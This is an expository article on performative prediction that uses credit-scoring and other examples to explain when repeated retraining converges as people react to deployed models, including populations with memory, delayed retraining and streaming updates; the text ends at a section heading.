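# Performative prediction when influence builds up: populations with memory, reinforcement learning and several learners

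## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. In the standard example, a lender fits a scoring rule to past repayment records, then uses the rule to decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Applicants learn what the rule counts and adjust, perhaps by paying down a card or closing a spare credit line before they apply. The next records therefore come from people who have already reacted to the rule. The lender fits a new rule to those records, applicants react to it, and the cycle repeats. Sometimes this loop settles on a rule that retraining no longer changes, but it can also swing back and forth or move ever further from where it began.

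This can happen even if applicants aren't gaming anything. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that a high predicted risk can lead to a high interest rate, which itself makes default more likely.

Long before machine learning, in 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would move the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied with a geometric argument that a forecast can remain correct after publication. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents the argument in one dimension. Suppose the prediction and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and a curve shows the outcome that each published prediction would cause. If the curve has no jumps, it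 must meet the diagonal, where the prediction equals the outcome it causes. The argument doesn't guarantee that a lender who retrains every quarter will reach such a prediction.

People respond to scoring rules, though inconsistently. Some Americans have paid to become authorised users on a stranger's credit card to benefit from its good history. The credit-scoring company FICO later announced that it would restore authorised-user accounts to its FICO 08 score, with a method to limit the effect of such tampering. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured how people respond in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their phone app imitated digital lending products and paid cash to users, for instance, if it predicted from their phone habits that they were high earners. Disclosing the rule cut the predictive performance of standard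 models by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a model designed to anticipate manipulation. Participants who saw the rule's weights mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, though their responses varied a lot. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) notes that participants in this experiment who could not see the weights often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction or not at all.

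That evidence covers one turn of the loop, and there is less evidence about many turns. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. The results below come from mathematics and simulation.

### Stable and optimal models

The symbol θ stands for a model's parameters, such as the weights a lender puts on income and open credit lines. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a record z, which in this example is one applicant's features and whether that person repaid. Training means choosing the θ with the lowest average loss. Textbook machine learning assumes the records come from one fixed distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the founding paper, replaced that distribution with a *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of records once model θ is in use.

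*Repeated retraining* fits each new model to the data produced under the last one, as if those data were fixed:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ(t)).

A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure returns it unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when every model is judged on the data it would itself produce. The lender can check stability by retraining on records it already holds and seeing whether the rule changes, but it can't check optimality this way because those records don't establish how applicants would behave under a rule it has never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing one hears challenges one's beliefs.

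### When retraining settles

Whether the loop settles depends on how strongly the population reacts and how strongly the learner reacts back. Three quantities capture this.

- *Sensitivity*, ε, bounds how far the data can move when the model moves by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement of the data by the earth mover's distance W, the smallest average distance by which one must shift records to turn one distribution into the other. In symbols, W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.
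- *Smoothness*, β, bounds how much the slope of the loss, taken with respect to the model, can change when a record changes by one unit: ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.
- *Curvature*, μ, is the least rate at which the slope grows as the model moves away from its best value. A loss with large μ is a steep bowl, and one with μ = 0 can have a flat bottom or no bottom at all. The technical name is strong convexity.

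Now take two scoring rules a distance d apart. The populations they produce differ by at most εd. At any given model, the average slope of the loss therefore differs between the two populations by at most βεd. Retraining on one population stops at the model where the slope is zero. On the other population the slope at that same model is at most βεd, and since slopes change by at least μ per unit of movement, the other minimum lies no more than βεd/μ away. Writing G(θ) for the model that retraining produces after θ,

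‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/μ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If the contraction factor εβ/μ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting points closer together. By a standard fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. At εβ/μ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to it about a thousandfold. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/μ if at least a share α of each round's data comes from a source the model does not influence.

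Perdomo and colleagues also show that all of the assumptions are needed. For example, let the model be a number θ between −1 and 1, let the outcome be y = εθ, and let the loss be βyθ, which has no curvature in θ when y is fixed. The point θ = 0 is stable, but from any positive θ, retraining jumps to −1, then to 1, and keeps alternating between the two, however small the influence ε is. Without curvature, even a small change in the data can move the best model from one end of the range to the other.

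The condition guarantees convergence in the worst case, but a loop that violates it may still settle. The same paper simulates a lender using 18,357 real credit records and a logistic-regression rule, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability of default. Applicants could alter three of the ten features, including the number of open credit lines, and each applicant shifted those features by ε times the rule's weight on them. The paper assumes this response, and also assumes that gaming the features doesn't change repayment. Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and failed to converge for large ε, as the theory predicts. But only one of the values tried, ε = 0.01, met the formal condition, so some of the loops settled without meeting it.

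### One equation, four behaviours

The smallest useful example has a single number θ as its model. The model predicts an outcome y, and the prediction shifts that outcome along a straight line, y = a + bθ. The constant a is what would happen if the prediction were zero, and b is the strength of the feedback. The loss is squared error, (y − θ)². For data fixed at y the best prediction is y itself, so retraining gives

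θ(t+1) = a + bθ(t).

A stable model θ* must satisfy θ* = a + bθ*, hence θ* = a/(1 − b). Subtracting one equation from the other gives θ(t+1) − θ* = b(θ(t) − θ*), so after t rounds the starting error has been multiplied by b to the power t. For this loss β and μ are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so εβ/μ is exactly |b|. Here the contraction condition is the precise boundary. With a = 1 and a first model of θ = 0:

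| b | Successive models | Stable model | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 … | 2 | steady approach |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 … | 2/3 | alternating approach |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488 … | about 0.45 | growing oscillation |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368 … | −5 | runaway |

When b is above zero, predictions are self-fulfilling, because a higher prediction raises the outcome. A borrower rated risky pays more interest and defaults more often, and a video that a platform expects to be popular gets a prominent slot. When b is below zero, predictions are self-defeating, because a higher prediction lowers the outcome. A school that predicts a student is likely to drop out gives the student extra help, and the chance falls, which is the purpose of the prediction. The sign of b also determines whether the models stay on one side of the stable value or jump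 back and forth across it as they approach or leave it. The size of b determines whether they approach it at all. With b = 0.5, they do approach it, but the stable value is twice the outcome that a prediction of zero would have produced.

In the runaway case a stable model still exists, at −5, but retraining moves other models away from it. Successive models increase without limit if the first is slightly above −5 and decrease without limit if it is slightly below. At b = 1 the equation has no stable model, and at b = −1 the models alternate between 0 and 1 indefinitely.

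A straight-line response also lets outcomes grow without limit, which default rates cannot do. But retraining can fail to settle even when outcomes are bounded. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The response jumps over the diagonal in Simon's picture, which means that no prediction matches the outcome it produces and no stable model exists. Even when no single model is stable, a random choice among several can be. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) develops this idea.

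Growing oscillation (b < −1) and runaway growth (b > 1) need different remedies, even though |b| exceeds 1 in both cases. Suppose the learner moves only a fraction η of the way towards the retrained model each round. This multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − b) each round. For b = −1.2 and η = 0.25, the factor is 0.45, and the oscillation dies out. For b = 1.2, the factor is 1 + 0.2η, which exceeds 1 for every positive η, so smaller steps only slow the error's growth. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves a general version of this result for models with many parameters that learn from one sample at a time. Suitably small steps work whenever b is below 1, however negative it is. Training on data from earlier rounds can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that this can beat the best guarantee available to a learner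 that uses only the latest data.

For strong positive feedback, Hardt uses regularisation, a penalty λθ² on large predictions. Retraining becomes θ(t+1) = (a + bθ(t))/(1 + λ), which converges whenever |b| is below 1 + λ. With a = 1, b = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, the models converge to about 3.33, but the outcome under that model is 1 + 1.2 × 3.33 = 5, so the prediction stays a third too low. Hardt argues that across many items the *ranking* is still correct even though the levels are not, provided the feedback is equally strong for every item. A correct ranking is enough for ordering videos, but setting interest rates requires accurate levels.

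### Why stable need not mean best

In the scalar example, the stable model is also optimal. A model θ has loss (a + bθ − θ)² on the outcome it produces, and this loss is zero at θ = a/(1 − b). The stable and optimal models usually differ when some error is unavoidable, because a model can then lower its loss by making its target easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + mx + εθx, where m is the coin's own bias. Under squared loss, the stable model is θ = m/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = m/(1 − 2ε). If m = ε = 0.2 and x = 1, the stable model predicts 75% heads, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts about 83%, and heads come up about 77% of the time. Its prediction is less accurate, but its loss is lower (0.183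 against 0.188) because predicting a higher chance of heads makes heads more likely, and the outcome is then easier to predict.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining can converge to the worst available model. Deploying model θ concentrates the data at z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (μ/2)θ². Retraining multiplies θ by εβ/μ each round, so θ converges to zero whenever that factor is below 1. The loss of a model on the data it produces is (μ/2 − εβ)θ². If εβ/μ is between 1/2 and 1, this loss is negative everywhere except at zero, so retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

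Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/μ of each other, where L bounds how fast the loss can change with the data. This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' example, where L is so large that the bound doesn't rule out any distance that matters. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however predictions influence them, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

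### What the one-step picture leaves out

The distribution map depends only on the deployed model, so the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it. But real applicants take months or years to learn a rule, and they start from habits they formed under the last one. A *transition map* accounts for this by taking both the current distribution and the new model as inputs.

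The map also assumes a single learner. But an applicant refused by one bank may try another, so each bank's data depend on its rivals' rules. The map further assumes that the learner sees every outcome, but a lender observes repayment only on loans it granted. If its rule wrongly rejects a group of people, it gets no repayment records from that group that could reveal the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this problem.

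Finally, the one-step picture leaves out decisions whose consequences unfold over time. These are usually described in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of actions. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is what the learner does in it. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action. After each action the learner receives a *reward*, a number whose total over time it tries to maximize. *Discounting* multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. For the lender, the state could be the present pool of applicants, the action the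 scoring rule it deploys, and the reward the negative of its loss. A lender with γ = 0 cares only about this quarter's errors. With γ close to 1, it may accept worse predictions now if that makes applicants easier to predict later.

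## How does a population's memory of past models change retraining?

How much memory matters depends on how quickly people react compared with how often the learner retrains. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic can settle within hours after navigation apps recommend a new route. But a lender that retrains every quarter fits each rule to people who are still reacting to the previous one. Some of them still follow advice that suited the rule before that.

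Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, describe such a population with a transition map, written Tr. In round t the lender deploys θ(t), and the population moves from its old distribution d(t−1) to

d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t)).

The lender bears the loss of θ(t) on d(t), then retrains to get θ(t+1) = G(d(t)), where G(d) is the model with the lowest average loss on d. Here the distribution as a whole has a memory, whereas in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (Li and Wai, 2021) each individual has one, like an applicant who needs months to build up a credit history.

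### Resting distributions and stable pairs

Next quarter's records now depend on two things, the present population and the new rule, and a bound on influence has to cover both. Brown and colleagues call a transition map ε-*jointly sensitive* if, for any two populations and any two models,

W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ εW(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The first term limits how much of the difference between two populations remains after a round in which both face the same model. The second limits how different two populations that started the same can become when they face different models.

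Suppose the lender stops retraining and keeps one rule θ forever. If ε is below 1, any two populations facing that rule grow more alike each round, and every population approaches the same *resting distribution*, the one that θ leaves unchanged. If ε is 1 or more, applicants might alternate between two patterns of behaviour indefinitely.

A *stable pair* is a model and a population such that the population doesn't change while the model is deployed, and the model has the lowest loss on that population. The definition includes the population because a lender could deploy the model from a stable pair and still find that retraining changes it next quarter, if applicants hadn't finished adjusting to it.

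### Why the condition tightens

Take two copies of the loop that start from different populations and different models, and add the two differences together:

gap = W(d, d′) + ‖θ − θ′‖.

After one round, joint sensitivity says that the populations differ by at most ε × gap. Retraining on two populations a distance w apart gives models at most βw/μ apart, by the same slope argument as in the memoryless case. The new models therefore differ by at most (β/μ)ε × gap. Adding the two pieces,

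new gap ≤ ε(1 + β/μ) × old gap.

If ε(1 + β/μ) is below 1, there is exactly one stable pair, and retraining approaches it geometrically from any start.

Without memory, Perdomo and colleagues needed only εβ/μ < 1. The new condition is stricter by an amount that depends on the loss. In both papers, β also bounds how fast the loss's slope changes as the model moves, so β is at least μ. The limit on ε falls from 1 to ½ when β equals μ, but only from 0.1 to about 0.091 when β is ten times μ.

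The extra 1 in the bracket comes from accumulation. A model that is one unit away from another can shift the population by at most ε in the first round. The population carries part of that shift forward, which adds at most ε² in the second round, ε³ in the third, and so on. The total is at most ε/(1 − ε), and Brown and colleagues prove that this also bounds the distance between the two resting distributions. Replacing ε with ε/(1 − ε) in the memoryless condition gives ε(1 + β/μ) < 1. The stricter condition is therefore the memoryless one applied to a model's long-run influence instead of its influence after one round.

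### A loop that runs away only because of memory

A one-number example in the same paper shows that the stricter condition is necessary. The loss is (d − θ)², for which β = μ = 2, and the limit on ε is therefore ½. Outcomes and predictions are both at least 1, and

next outcome = 1 + εd + εθ.

Retraining sets θ equal to the last outcome d, and the next outcome is then 1 + 2εd. Starting from d = 1:

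| ε | Successive outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95, 3.36 … | converges to 5 |
| 0.6 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, 7.44 … | grows without limit |

At ε = 0.6, solving for a stable outcome gives −5, which lies outside the permitted range, so no stable pair exists.

Memory and retraining can be unstable together even when each is stable alone. With ε = 0.6 and a fixed model θ, the outcome settles at 2.5 + 1.5θ. If the population had no memory, the next outcome would be 1 + 0.6θ, and retraining would converge to 2.5. When memory and retraining are combined, the population keeps 0.6 of the last outcome, and the retrained model, which copies that outcome, adds another 0.6 of it. Each round therefore feeds back 1.2 times the last outcome, and a factor above 1 makes the loop unstable.

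The comparison with the memoryless version is a little unfair, though, because deleting the term εd removes much of the model's influence along with the memory. Raising θ by one unit and leaving it there eventually raises the outcome by 1.5 with memory, but by only 0.6 without it. Retraining would also diverge in a memoryless population with a response of 1.5. The memory in this example adds to the model's total influence, and memory that only spreads the same influence over more rounds behaves quite differently.

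### Memory that only slows the response

In the *geometric response*, another example from Brown and colleagues, only part of the population reacts each round:

Tr(d; θ) = (1 − δ)d + δD(θ).

D(θ) is an ordinary distribution map, and δ is a share between 0 and 1. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) suggests that δ can be interpreted as the share of people who become aware of the deployed model in each round. If the model stays fixed, a share (1 − δ)ⁿ of the old distribution remains after n rounds, and the population converges to D(θ), which it would have reached immediately without memory.

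Now let the average outcome under D(θ) be a + bθ, as in the straight-line loop with squared error. Retraining sets the model to the average of the latest records, which gives

θ(t+1) = (1 − δ)θ(t) + δ(a + bθ(t)).

The stable value is still a/(1 − b). Each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − δ(1 − b). A learner that moves a fraction η of the way to the retrained model produces the same factor with η in place of δ, so a slow population has the same effect as a learner taking small steps. The table gives the factor for the four feedback strengths used earlier.

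| b | Everyone responds (δ = 1) | Half respond (δ = 0.5) | A tenth respond (δ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 | 0.78 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 |

The loop converges when b lies between 1 − 2/δ and 1. That range is −1 to 1 when everyone responds at once, and −3 to 1 when half the population responds each round (δ = 0.5). At b = −1.2, the loop oscillates with growing error if everyone responds, but converges very fast if half do. At b = 0.5 it converges in both cases, but takes longer when the population responds slowly. At b = 1.2 it diverges for every δ, and a slow response only makes this harder to notice. The error doubles about every four rounds when everyone responds and about every 35 when a tenth do, so a lender watching a few quarters of data could easily mistake the slower divergence for stability.

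For models with many parameters, and any distribution map with sensitivity ε, the slope argument gives a factor of at most 1 − δ(1 − εβ/μ). This is below 1 exactly when εβ/μ is below 1, so the condition is the same as without memory, and a slow response changes only the pace. The general theorem for jointly sensitive maps does not show this, because it uses one number to bound both memory and response. In a geometric response that number is at least 1 − δ, and the theorem can apply only when it is below ½, so it does not cover populations in which half the people or fewer respond each round.

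A learner that never discards data slows convergence in a similar way. Hardt analyses language models trained on a growing pool of text. Each round adds a batch of fresh human text and text from the current model, and each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. If half of every batch is human text, the model's distance from the human distribution falls roughly as 1/√t. Training on the newest batch alone would halve the distance every round. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* found that older data can also improve convergence. The scalar loop suggests that averaging over the past helps when retraining overshoots, because it damps the swings, but slows retraining that is already approaching steadily.

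### Retraining at once or waiting

*Delayed retraining* avoids fitting models to data from a population that has only partly adapted. The lender keeps each model in use until the population has nearly stopped changing, and only then fits a new one. The loop then behaves almost as if the population had no memory.

Brown and colleagues found that this delay is unnecessary, though they had expected to need it. Immediate retraining comes within a small distance r of the stable pair in a number of rounds proportional to log(1/r), while their bound for delayed retraining is proportional to log²(1/r). Their proof for delayed retraining also covers only half as much long-run influence, because the lender always stops waiting slightly before the population has settled. The lender also has to know ε to work out how long to wait.

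In the example where the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, retraining less often reduces the error more per retraining but less per round. At ε = 0.4, immediate retraining multiplies the error by 0.8 each round, or 0.64 over two rounds. Holding each model for two rounds multiplies it by 0.72 over those two rounds, with half as many retrainings. Waiting until the population has fully settled gives the lowest factor per retraining, 0.67, but takes many rounds. At ε = 0.6, waiting doesn't help, because the settled outcome rises by 1.5 for each unit of θ.

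With self-defeating predictions, waiting can even break a loop that works. In the geometric response, holding a model for n rounds before retraining has the same effect as raising the responding share from δ to 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. Take δ = 0.5 and b = −1.2:

| Rounds each model is held | Share that has responded | Error factor per retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.93 |
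| 4 | 0.94 | −1.06 |

When a lender retrains every round, half of the population has not yet reacted to the latest model. This keeps retraining stable, and the model converges almost immediately. If the lender instead waits four rounds to get cleaner data, the model oscillates more and more widely.

The main argument for waiting is that platforms can deploy only a limited number of models. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, observe that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They leave open whether their method for reducing deployments extends to populations with memory. The same choice about waiting arises in reinforcement learning, when policies are retrained instead of predictive models.

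### Groups that hear about a new model at different times

Some applicants have a financial adviser who reads the lender's announcements, and others learn the rules from friends a year later. Brown and colleagues model this with k groups of equal size. The first group reacts to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on, with the k-th reacting to the model from k − 1 rounds earlier. Each round, every group after the first takes on the distribution that the group ahead of it had in the previous round.

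These groups copy old behaviour exactly, so the transition map has no joint sensitivity constant below 1 and the general theorem doesn't apply. A separate proof shows that retraining converges whenever εβ/μ is below 1, where ε is the sensitivity of the shared response D(θ). Here too, delay without accumulation gives the same convergence condition as for a population without memory.

The convergence rate in their theorem, k(1 − εβ/μ)ᵗ, is a slip. It would mean that retraining converges fastest when the model's influence is strongest. The proof shows that the error is multiplied by at most εβ/μ every k rounds, which gives a rate of (εβ/μ)^(t/k). The bound is the same whether the lender retrains every round or waits k rounds for all groups to catch up.

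In the straight-line loop, the two schedules differ in a way the bound doesn't show. Suppose there are three groups, b = 0.5, and everyone starts out adapted to the same model. After 12 rounds, retraining every round has cut the model's error to about 1.6% of its initial size, while retraining every third round has cut it to 6.3%. But retraining every third round reduces the error more per retraining, since it reaches 6.3% with four retrainings, and retraining every round has only reached 21% after its first four. The choice matters more if b is −1.2, because retraining every round then converges and retraining every third round diverges.

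Brown and colleagues compared immediate and delayed retraining by adding groups to Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation. They gave each of three groups a copy of all 18,357 records and ran 300 rounds at ε = 1, 25 and 75. Delayed retraining converged in fewer retrainings at ε = 1 and 25, but immediate retraining converged in fewer rounds in every setting they tried. At ε = 1 and 25, both schedules reached high accuracy well before the models stopped changing, so a lender that cares mainly about accuracy may not need to wait for stability. At ε = 75, accuracy rose much more slowly under the delayed schedule.

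Brown and colleagues also tested whether groups that learn about the model sooner benefit. They compared the groups by negative rate, the share of a group that the model predicts is unlikely to default. At ε = 25, over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group had 2.37% more negative predictions than the worst-informed under immediate retraining and 2.09% more under delayed retraining. The gap then closed as the loop converged. They had conjectured that delayed retraining would be fairer because it waits for the slower groups, but neither schedule had a clear advantage. Ten further runs, in which the groups started from different random samples, gave much the same results, except that immediate retraining sometimes converged more slowly at ε = 75.

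The simulation covers only one kind of memory. Applicants compute each change from their original features, not from the features they had last quarter, so groups respond late but their changes don't accumulate. The simulation also assumes that groups differ only in when they learn about a new model. If the worst-informed applicants were also the ones most harmed by a rejection, equal rates in the end would do little to make up for the first ten rounds.

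### The best model in the long run

When a population has memory, a model's loss depends on which models came before it, so comparing models requires a convention. Brown and colleagues compare them by *long-run loss*, a model's loss on its own resting distribution, and call a model optimal if no other model has a lower long-run loss. This definition requires ε to be below 1, because otherwise a resting distribution may not exist.

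Retraining finds a stable model, which may not be optimal, but the two can't be arbitrarily far apart. Let s be the distance between them. On the stable population, the optimal model does worse than the stable one by at least μs²/2, because of the curvature of the loss. Yet on its own resting population it does at least as well as the stable model does on the stable one. The difference between the two populations has to make up for that deficit. They are at most εs/(1 − ε) apart, and if the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in the data, they can make up at most Lεs/(1 − ε). Therefore

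s ≤ 2Lε/(μ(1 − ε)).

Without memory, the bound was 2Lε/μ. Wherever the convergence theorem applies, ε is below ½, and memory increases the bound by a factor of less than two. The bound is still useless when L is large.

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) points out that a learner looking for the optimal model itself can't sample from the population's resting distribution before the population reaches it. One solution is to wait, as Ray and colleagues do by holding each decision fixed for several rounds before improving it. They tested this on a simulation built from San Francisco's experiment with street-parking prices, where drivers need time to notice a new price and change their routine. Their prices brought occupancy closer to the city's target while lowering parking rates overall.

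Izzo and colleagues extrapolate a model's long-run effect from recent rounds instead of waiting for the population to settle. Their method estimates how far the next population moves when the model changes by one unit, and what fraction of a shift in the population carries over to the next round. In one dimension, the long-run effect of a one-unit change is the first number divided by one minus the second. In the earlier example at ε = 0.4, that is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The method assumes that the data follow a known type of distribution, such as a mixture of bell curves, in which only certain parameters move.

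Long-run loss measures only how well a model does after the population has settled. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a model that is best for a settled population may do badly while people are still adapting. If applicants take three years to adapt and the lender replaces its rule every year, the population never settles.

### Can anyone measure the memory?

All the guarantees for retraining with memory depend on how sensitive the transition map is, which nobody has measured for a real lender. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution chooses its loss function but has no clear way to check that a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements that plain retraining is sensible if the world isn't too sensitive to its history or to the institution's choices.

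A lender's retraining history can mislead it even when the straight-line model is right. Hardt shows that without memory, three successive models are enough to work out the feedback strength b. If only a share δ of the population responds each round, the lender can work out only the combined factor 1 − δ(1 − b) from the same three models. A factor of 0.75 could mean that everyone responds with b = 0.75 or that half respond with b = 0.5. The stable model is the same in both cases, but the effect of waiting longer between retrainings is different. The lender could tell the two cases apart by keeping one model in place for several rounds, because the gap between outcomes and their resting level would shrink to 1 − δ of its previous size each round. Izzo and colleagues get the variation they need by adding small random changes to the model.

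The map might also change over time. In Hardt's linear model, if the absolute value of the feedback strength always stays below some fixed limit less than 1, the influence of the first model still shrinks geometrically, though retraining may not settle on a single model. If the response follows a repeating seasonal pattern, the models settle into a matching cycle.

Thresholds are a more serious problem. Farina and Perdomo argue that the usual assumption of weak, smoothly varying influence is false in many applications. If a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, a tiny change in the model can move a patient past the cutoff and abruptly change the outcome. No finite ε bounds such a jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* drops the sensitivity assumption by accepting a weaker goal, a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable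 model.

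## Can a learner keep up from few samples while the world also drifts?

In the results so far, the lender sees its whole population after every deployment. In practice, loan applications arrive a few at a time, and each is a noisy sample of how people respond to the current rule. The economy also changes for reasons unrelated to the lender.

The standard method for learning from a stream of records is stochastic gradient descent. After each record z, the learner moves the model a little in the direction that would have lowered the loss on it:

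θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(z; θ(t)).

The *step size* η controls how far the model moves. With squared error ½(y − θ)², the update is θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η(y − θ(t)), so the model moves a fraction η of the way to the latest outcome.

### Deploying after every record, or waiting

A learner can update a model without deploying it, and only deployment changes the population. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for deployment. *Greedy deployment* releases the updated model after every record. *Lazy deployment* updates the model many times on records collected under one deployed model, then releases the result.

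Under greedy deployment, the loss pulls the model towards its best value with a strength of at least μ, but each move also shifts the population, which can cancel up to εβ of that pull. The remainder, μ − εβ, acts as the effective curvature. If it is positive and the step size after k records shrinks in proportion to 1/k, so does the average squared distance from the stable model. The rate is the same as without feedback, but the constant is larger. When εβ/μ is 0.9, the effective curvature is a tenth of μ, and the long-run bound is about a hundred times larger than with no feedback.

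Lazy deployment imitates full retraining. If the learner collects about kʳ records before its k-th release, the squared distance falls roughly as 1/kʳ. A larger r therefore means fewer deployments. For a squared distance of 0.0001, and ignoring constants, the bounds give:

| Schedule | Deployments | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, r = 2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy, r = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

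The last row is too optimistic when feedback is strong. If each deployment multiplies the distance by 0.9, even full retraining on unlimited data needs about 44 deployments to cut that distance a hundredfold.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested both schedules on a simulated outcome whose mean rises with the prediction. Greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. They found the same pattern in the credit simulator, now supplying one record at a time. Greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, and lazy deployment did clearly better at ε = 100, which is far outside the range the theory covers.

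The advice to wait when feedback is strong may not apply to self-defeating predictions, which the first simulation left out. When this kind of feedback is strong, a linear feedback loop still converges if the learner takes small steps, but long waits bring back the growing oscillation seen with full retraining.

### When one record depends on the last

Greedy deployment, as analysed above, needs each record to be a fresh draw from the population's full response to the current model. An applicant who is still building up a credit history can't provide one. Li and Wai, in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, let each record depend on the previous one as well as on the model. The records form a *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which the next value depends on the past only through the present one. The deployed model controls the chain's transition probabilities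 P. Each round has two steps:

1. Draw z(k+1) from P(· | z(k); θ(k)).
2. Set θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η(k+1)∇ℓ(z(k+1); θ(k)) and deploy it.

If the learner held θ fixed, the chain would converge to the distribution D(θ). Because θ keeps changing, the records lag behind it. Consecutive records also resemble each other. In the main example, a random subset of applicants notices the current rule each round. These applicants each take one small step to improve their features, and the lender then samples one applicant from the whole population.

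The convergence theorem keeps the earlier conditions on the loss, along with εβ < μ. It also requires three things of the records:

- The gradient from any single record stays within a bounded distance of the average gradient, where the bound may grow in proportion to the model's distance from the stable one.
- The chain forgets its starting point fast enough. Geometric convergence to D(θ) is sufficient.
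- A small change in θ changes the chain's behaviour only slightly.

For small enough, slowly decreasing steps, the average squared distance from the stable model after k records is at most

(initial squared distance) × (product of 1 − η(i)(μ − εβ)/2 over rounds i = 1 to k) + Cη(k).

If η(k) is a suitable constant divided by k, this again gives a convergence rate of 1/k. The chain's *mixing time*, roughly the number of rounds before its starting state stops mattering, affects the constant C and the largest step size the theorem allows. Slow adaptation therefore delays convergence but doesn't change the condition for it, as in the geometric response.

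The lag does no lasting harm because the steps shrink. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) tracks the distance between the current population and the one the current decision would eventually produce. This distance shrinks by a constant factor each round and grows only when the decision changes. If a tenth of the population responds each round, the distance settles at no more than nine times the eventual effect of one round's change in the decision. Smaller changes therefore bring the population closer to its resting distribution, and the learner doesn't need to pause. The analysis covers many nonlinear responses, but its main assumption rules out populations that could settle in several states. The paper uses this analysis to seek the best long-run decision instead of a stable one.

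Correlated errors need separate treatment because they average out more slowly than independent ones. Li and Wai split each gradient error into a part that averages to zero given the past and a difference between consecutive terms. Most of these differences cancel when the errors add up over many rounds.

In their credit simulation, convergence was slightly slower when applicants adapted more slowly. In a second simulation, of a single average, errors were smaller under a slower chain. This doesn't show that slow adaptation helps in general, because each record in that chain is a weighted average of the last record and a new draw, so slowing the chain also makes individual records vary less.

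### Following a stable model that moves

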